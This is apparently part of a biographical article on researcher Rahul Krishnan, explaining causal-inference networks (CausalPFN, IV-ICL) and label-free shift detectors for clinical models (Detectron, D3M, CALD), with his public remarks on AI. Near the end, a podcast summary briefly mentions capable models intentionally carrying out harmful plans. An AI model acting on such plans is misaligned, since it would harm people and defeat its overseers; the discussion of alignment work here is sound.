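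They measured confounding as the true average effect minus the raw difference between treated and untreated. In the hospital example this is 10 − (−14) = 24 points, or about half a standard deviation of the outcome. They drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows from each network's training prior and found that the measure clustered tightly around zero. Because the raw difference is usually close to the true effect in such data, training on it biases a network's estimates toward the raw difference. The measure is only about −0.02 on IHDP, where CausalPFN had its widest lead.

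This seems to contradict the proof that CausalPFN's estimates converge to the true value. Melnychuk and colleagues reconcile the two by distinguishing general consistency from frequentist consistency. General consistency means that the estimate eventually reaches the true value, which a broad enough prior can achieve. Frequentist consistency also requires the network's uncertainty to match that of the best classical estimators, whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n patients. An estimate can meet the first standard but fail the second if its bias shrinks too slowly. Suppose the bias shrinks as 1/n^(1/4). With 10,000 patients, the bias is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. With 100 million, they are 0.01 and 0.0001. The bias is ten times smaller but has grown from 10 standard errors to 100, so the interval misses the true value by more relative to its width.

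For some very general priors, the bias may never vanish. Nobody can calculate which case applies to CausalPFN, because its prior and network are too complicated. The evidence for bias is that its prior has the shape that causes bias in simpler Bayesian models.

The repair is a one-step posterior correction, which checks the predictions against the observed outcomes and adds the weighted average error to the estimate:

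corrected effect = predicted effect + mean of [(A − π) / (π(1 − π))] × (Y − μ)

Here A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, π is a patient's probability of treatment, Y is the outcome and μ is the network's prediction of it. Suppose a network predicts that 50% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones recover, with or without the drug, so its estimated effect is zero. Its predictions are correct for the two groups of 80 patients, but in the two groups of 20, recovery was 10 percentage points lower than predicted for untreated severe patients and 10 points higher for treated mild ones. Correcting either error raises the estimated effect, and each of these 40 patients has a weight of five, so the total correction is 40 × 5 × 0.10 / 200 = 0.10. Adding this to the network's estimate of zero gives the true effect of 10 points.

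The full method applies this correction to many draws from the network's posterior, which corrects the interval as well as the estimate. It works even with errors in both π and μ, as long as the product of those errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. CausalPFN does not estimate π, so Melnychuk and colleagues used TabPFN to estimate it.

On synthetic data with strong confounding (about half a standard deviation), the correction usually brought the networks closer to the classical answer. On 77 ACIC datasets, it helped TabPFN but changed little for CausalPFN. At one temperature setting, the uncorrected CausalPFN was closest to the classical answer in 54% of runs. Melnychuk and colleagues suggest that ACIC's confounding resembles the training prior, and that training on known effects may already remove much of the bias. Beyond about 5,000 training rows, the correction's error term began to grow again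 because TabPFN estimates treatment probabilities near 0 or 1 poorly. The researchers consider current PFNs useful mainly for medium-sized datasets.

### When confounding is unrecorded

The hospital that never recorded severity cannot make this kind of correction, but its data still rule out some effects. Giving all 200 patients the drug would cure 58 if none of the 100 untreated patients would have recovered on it, and 158 if all of them would have. The recovery rate with the drug is therefore between 29% and 79%, and the same reasoning puts the rate without it between 36% and 86%. The effect is between −57 and +43 percentage points, a range too wide to be of much use.

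An instrument can narrow the range of possible treatment effects. Suppose a hospital held a lottery and sent the winners a letter recommending a drug. The letter is an instrument because it is sent at random, changes who takes the drug, and affects recovery in no other way. Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2026) train a prior-data fitted network (PFN) in *IV-ICL* to estimate bounds on the average effect from such data. In the simulated training data, each person has a response to the letter and an outcome under each treatment, so the true effect is known even though the dataset hides the confounding. The network outputs a distribution over possible average effects, and the bounds exclude the lowest and highest 0.5% of that distribution.

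This works only if the distribution covers every effect that the data allow. Variational inference, the method behind the deep Markov models, tends to settle on one part of the range of possible effects because it penalises a model for covering too much, whereas PFN training penalises a model for leaving possibilities out. The simulator also has to produce a wide range of true effects, so Balazadeh and colleagues adjust it until the effects span most of the range from −1 to 1.

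On synthetic data with known limits, IV-ICL's interval contained the whole permitted range in every run, while the same Bayesian approach with variational inference never did. For more realistic tests, the researchers took randomised trials, hid some of the variables, and simulated a lottery and a confounded choice of treatment. They kept only the people whose simulated treatment matched their real one, which preserves the trial's effect. On a trial of school class sizes with a weak instrument, IV-ICL's interval covered 23% of the widest possible range and contained the trial's result every time. Among the other methods that always contained the result, the narrowest interval covered 66%. IV-ICL was also at least 20 times faster than the alternatives on this trial.

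The trial-based check is lenient because an interval passes if it contains the trial's result. Several of the older methods estimate the exact limits of what the data allow. An interval a third as wide may be narrow because of the training prior and leave out effects that the data cannot exclude. The older estimates may also be too wide. IV-ICL has no formal guarantee when real data differ from its simulations. Its training so far covers only yes-or-no outcomes, so continuous outcomes are converted when it is used.

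SurvivalPFN extends the group's pretrained approach to survival analysis. Simulation is similarly appealing there because the time of death is known even for simulated patients who drop out of a study.

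## Detecting model failure, and his public statements on AI

Hospitals use risk scores to warn of sepsis and to help decide who should get a new liver. In *De-Mystifying Healthcare AI with Rahul Krishnan*, Krishnan told the investment firm Radical Ventures that his group was designing such scores with doctors at University Health Network. Once a score is in clinical use, he asked, "Can we trust it?" A model works on data like its training data, but it can fail in unexpected ways when patterns in patient data change. The interview is undated but probably from 2022, since the same newsletter mentions the satellite company Pixxel's SpaceX launch that April.

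The obvious way to detect a failing model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but outcomes are often known too late. A five-year prediction about a transplanted liver, for example, can't be confirmed until five years have passed. In other cases a specialist has to supply the right answer, which is expensive. And if a warning leads doctors to treat a patient who then survives, nobody learns whether that patient would have died without treatment.

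A hospital sees a model's inputs straight away, but many changes in them don't make the model less accurate. Suppose a score is right for 90% of patients under 70 and 70% of older ones. If 80% of patients are under 70, it is right 86% of the time. If only 40% are under 70, accuracy drops to 78%. But if the hospital starts admitting more women, and the score is equally accurate for both sexes, accuracy stays the same. A test that only compares new patients with earlier ones would raise an alarm in both cases, and staff who get too many pointless alarms stop reading them.

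Krishnan's group has published three methods for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones without using patient outcomes. All three assume covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes but patients with the same recorded characteristics still have the same chance of each outcome. A new drug that halves deaths among otherwise identical patients breaks this assumption. A risk score built before the drug would then overstate their risk, and none of the three methods is designed to detect this. The gap is serious because the changing standard of care was what worried Krishnan when he won the Amazon award.

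### Detectron

Many different models can fit the same training data equally well. If they all give the same answers for a new group of patients, the training data have more or less settled those answers. If some of them contradict the deployed model, its answers for the new group are partly guesswork. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. It works as follows:

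1. Record the deployed model's predictions for a batch of new patients.
2. Train a second model of the same type to be right on the original training data and to contradict the deployed model on the new batch.
3. Set aside the patients on whom the second model succeeded, and train another model to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Train up to five models in this way. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch that at least one of them contradicted.
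4. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of familiar patients. Raise an alarm if the new batch's disagreement rate is higher than 95% of theirs.

The second model must not get familiar patients wrong in order to disagree with the deployed model on new ones. Each disagreement therefore has a weight of only 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new patients. With ten new patients, disagreeing on all of them has a total weight of 10/11, which is less than the weight of one correct answer on the training data. Training also stops if accuracy on familiar patients drops by more than 5%.

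A variant measures entropy, or how evenly the models' average prediction spreads over the possible answers. It usually detects more shifts, but the disagreement rate is easier to interpret. In a test on photographs, accuracy on the remaining images rose as Detectron removed those its models disagreed about, so the disputed images tended to be ones the deployed model had got wrong.

Ginsberg and colleagues prove that excess disagreement implies a shift. Suppose there is no shift, and a model's disagreements are counted on n fresh cases from each source. By symmetry, the new source can come out ahead at most half the time, less half the chance of a tie. The limit is

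p* = ½ (1 − C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ)

or about 41% for ten cases, so a higher probability means that the two sources differ. The theorem doesn't show that the difference is harmful. It also requires fresh cases that played no part in training, whereas Detectron trains and measures on the same small batch to avoid wasting data. In practice the comparison with familiar batches is what controls false alarms.

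The tests used three shifts known to reduce accuracy. One model was trained to diagnose heart disease in patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. Another looked for cancer in lymph node slides from a new hospital, and a third classified photographs from a slightly different collection. With only ten new cases, the entropy version detected the shift in 97% of trials on the slides, 45% on heart disease and 35% on the photographs. The best older methods detected it in 42%, 15% and 33%, respectively. Since all three shifts were harmful, the tests didn't measure how often Detectron raises an alarm when a shift is harmless.

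Detectron needs the original training data and has to train new models for every check. It can also miss harmful shifts if the deployed model's type is too simple, because there may be no other model of that type that disagrees with it.

Ginsberg and colleagues also point out the ethical risk that patients may get worse care if a hospital responds to an alarm by withholding the tool from groups unfamiliar to the model. For example, a model trained on light-skinned celebrities quickly and correctly set off the alarm when tested on people with darker skin. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse data as the first remedy.

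### D3M

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed D3M to work without retraining or access to the training data. Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping that data next to the model, and retraining on a live system is slow. The deployed model's last layer is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible scores for each patient instead of a single one. D3M draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from these ranges and records the largest share of patients on whom any set differs from the deployed model. It does this for 1,000 batches of patients similar to those in the training data, and raises an alarm if the share for a new batch falls in the top 10% of those results.

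This takes little computation, but it is a rougher search than Detectron's. D3M draws the alternative predictions separately for each patient, so the result depends mostly on how unsure the model is about the batch as a whole. D3M could therefore miss a model that is confidently wrong about new patients.

The proof covers an idealised version with two possible outcomes. A shift counts as deteriorating if some model that does well on the old patients disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new patients than on the old. For all other shifts, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. For deteriorating shifts, detection becomes nearly certain with enough patients if the largest possible disagreement is higher on the new patients than on the old. If it isn't, which can happen when the deployed model was poor to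 begin with, more patients do not help.

A real loss of accuracy always counts as deterioration in this sense, as long as the true rule is among the models considered. In the June 2025 version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues derive the converse, that deterioration means lost accuracy, on the condition that disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is an error rate on the old patients and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the two populations. But disagreement is itself such an event, so it cannot rise by more than κ, and no actual shift can meet the condition. The guarantee therefore limits alarms when disagreement doesn't rise, but experiments have to test whether a rise means lost accuracy.

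The table gives the percentage of harmful shifts that each method detected with 10 and with 50 new cases.

| Method and permitted false alarms | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement (5%) | 24 / 82 | 37 / 83 | 97 / 96 |
| Detectron, entropy (5%) | 45 / 100 | 35 / 92 | 97 / 100 |
| D3M (10%) | 38 / 69 | 40 / 74 | 89 / 99 |

Nguyen and colleagues describe D3M as comparable to the best methods, but their comparison leaves out the stronger entropy version of Detectron and allows D3M twice as many false alarms. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on heart disease with 50 patients. With 200 cases, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts on all three datasets, so it is better suited to monitoring a busy ward than to giving early warning from a handful of patients.

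The most realistic test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicted death within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on older records and ran it on each half-year of data from 2018 to 2021. The model's accuracy hardly changed, even in the first months of the pandemic, and D3M raised fewer alarms than other methods. This is the best evidence in the paper that D3M can avoid false alarms when a shift in the data is harmless.

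The matching test for harmful shift was easier. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was tested on growing numbers of patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.8% for the younger group. D3M and every other method detected the change.

D3M is sensitive to its settings, and Nguyen and colleagues chose them partly by how well D3M detected the same shifts used in the test. A hospital could not do this because it would not know what the next shift looked like. The researchers also excluded runs in which D3M raised false alarms on more than 10% of familiar batches, and continued until they had ten acceptable runs. A hospital could apply this check before switching the monitor on. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a committee review the alarms and decide whether to audit or retrain the model.

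### When to trust a pretrained network

The problem takes a new form in prior-data fitted networks, which are trained on simulated tables whose known rows and rows to be predicted come from the same source, so their predictions rely on the two matching. The networks also use the same weights for every dataset, so Detectron has no task-specific model to retrain. One response is to pretrain the network on simulated data that drift over time. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tried such a network in *When to Trust a PFN*, but it didn't close the accuracy gap and made matters worse on three datasets.

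Their own method, CALD, briefly changes the network's decoder, the last part, which turns its internal representation into a prediction. For 50 steps, CALD adjusts the decoder to be right on the anchor, a set of familiar cases with known outcomes, and to contradict its original predictions on the new batch. Then it measures the error on the anchor and restores the decoder.

Unexpectedly, a *low* error is the warning sign. If the new cases resemble the anchor, the two goals conflict, because the changes that spoil predictions for one also spoil them for the other. If the new cases are unfamiliar, the decoder can contradict itself on them and still improve on the anchor. In one small step of size η, the anchor error changes by approximately

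−η‖g_a‖² − η⟨g_a, g_e⟩

where g_a and g_e are the gradients for the anchor and the new batch. Suppose ‖g_a‖² is 1. If the inner product is −0.8, as it might be for familiar cases, the error falls by only 0.2η. If it is 0, the error falls by the full η. CALD repeats the procedure on 50 familiar batches and raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor error is in the lowest 5%.

With no shift, the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or about 7% here, where K is the number of familiar batches. This guarantee requires settings fixed in advance. It doesn't cover the main results, because Nguyen and colleagues tuned the learning rate on each dataset using known shifted data. They report that a fixed rate gave similar average detection, with false alarms close to the limit.

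A second theorem guarantees a lower anchor error under shift, but only when the shift is extreme. None of the ten datasets tested met that condition. The conflict between gradients behaved as predicted on nine of the ten, which supports the explanation, though not the proof.

The main test covered two networks, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets in batches of 128 cases. Seven shifts reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 points and counted as harmful. The table shows simple averages of the reported rates over the seven datasets in each group.

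| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Network's confidence in its top answer | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth (based on gradients) | 76% | 64% |
| Deep-kernel comparison of old and new data | 94% | 17% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD offers the best trade-off of the methods they compared. With TabICL, it has the best combined record in this table, but its lead over monitoring the network's confidence depends on one dataset, Adult Income, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. The confidence check raised a false alarm there every time, while CALD raised none. On the other six harmless shifts, the confidence check did slightly better, raising no alarm 52% of the time against 50% for CALD.

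CALD's results on medical data are mixed. It detected the heart disease shift in 71% of trials with either network, while several older methods detected it every time. On hospital readmissions for diabetes, where accuracy had slightly improved, it raised a false alarm at least 92% of the time. On tissue slides, it detected every harmful shift with TabICL but only 19% of them with TabPFN, possibly because TabPFN's decoder is much smaller.

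Nguyen and colleagues argue that some false alarms are unavoidable for this kind of monitor. Accuracy depends only on how many cases move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, while CALD reacts to movement anywhere. In the opening example, it might flag the extra women as readily as the extra older patients. The experiments also cover only classification, so they don't show whether CALD could detect CausalPFN's overconfidence on unfamiliar data.

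### Public statements

Krishnan's public comments on AI have mostly been about medicine. In April 2023 he told CTV News that regulation, particularly in health care, "has been playing catch-up over the years". He wanted it to catch up before AI tools had unintended consequences for patients. He warned of bias "baked into the model", citing kidney transplants as an example of the disparities a model might learn. Black people in the United States are four times as likely as white people to develop kidney failure, yet less likely to receive a transplant. He said Canada has too little data on such groups to measure these disparities well, but he thought it "naive" to conclude that it had none.

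Krishnan discussed wider risks in a May 2023 interview with Toronto Life, *I can see a world where we end up with robot doctors*. The day before, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Krishnan said he shared some of Hinton's concerns. He thought AI could cause a net loss of jobs, and he worried about tools that imitate public figures' voices, imagining a fake recording of a health minister recommending celery as a cure for cancer. He said limiting the harm would take "global coordination".

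He was less hopeful about the open letter that had asked AI developers to pause some of their work for six months. He doubted that any letter would stop them while they could make money by continuing. He wanted to prevent misuse that could hurt people, but he did not want to "halt everything entirely".

He was fairly optimistic about AI in medicine. He said it could speed up diagnosis and take over paperwork, but a doctor would still give the final diagnosis, and "no amount of AI" could make up for the shortage of health workers. In 2023, he said he had stopped trying to predict where the field would go, but guessed that "robot doctors" were ten years away if researchers tested and validated the models.

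When the interviewer asked whether people would be getting diagnoses from ChatGPT in the next few years, he also said that little was likely to change soon, because AI enters health care through long studies. The available evidence supports this only for formal care. The physician Amol Verma, one of his co-authors on D3M, wrote in *Don't fear the robo doctor*, a Maclean's article looking ahead to 2025, that current applications were meant to help clinicians, not replace them. In January 2026, CP24's *Can AI address inefficiencies in health care?* reported a similar view from Muhammad Mamdani, a Toronto specialist in medical AI, who thought AI would never replace physicians. Neither article gives figures for how many patients or clinicians use chatbots for diagnosis in 2026. Patients can consult a chatbot without waiting for a hospital to approve it, so the forecast may have held for hospitals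 but not for home use.

In April 2024 Krishnan and his Toronto colleague Beth Coleman launched a podcast, *What Now? AI*. Its questions included whether anyone can ensure "safety and alignment within AI systems", according to the University of Toronto's *How will AI change our world?* (2024). The second episode, summarised in the University of Toronto's *What Now?*, was about safety and regulation. One guest, Roger Grosse, who had worked on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, spoke of making sure that more capable models won't intentionally carry out harmful plans. Another guest, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, proposed a national registry of large models. It is unclear from the summary whether Krishnan agreed with them.

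Krishnan doesn't discuss humans losing control of AI or extinction in any of his three interviews. He agreed with Hinton about jobs and misinformation, but that doesn't show his position on these other risks. He may have discussed them elsewhere, since his University of Toronto site also lists a talk called "What should we do with AI?" and appearances on CBC.
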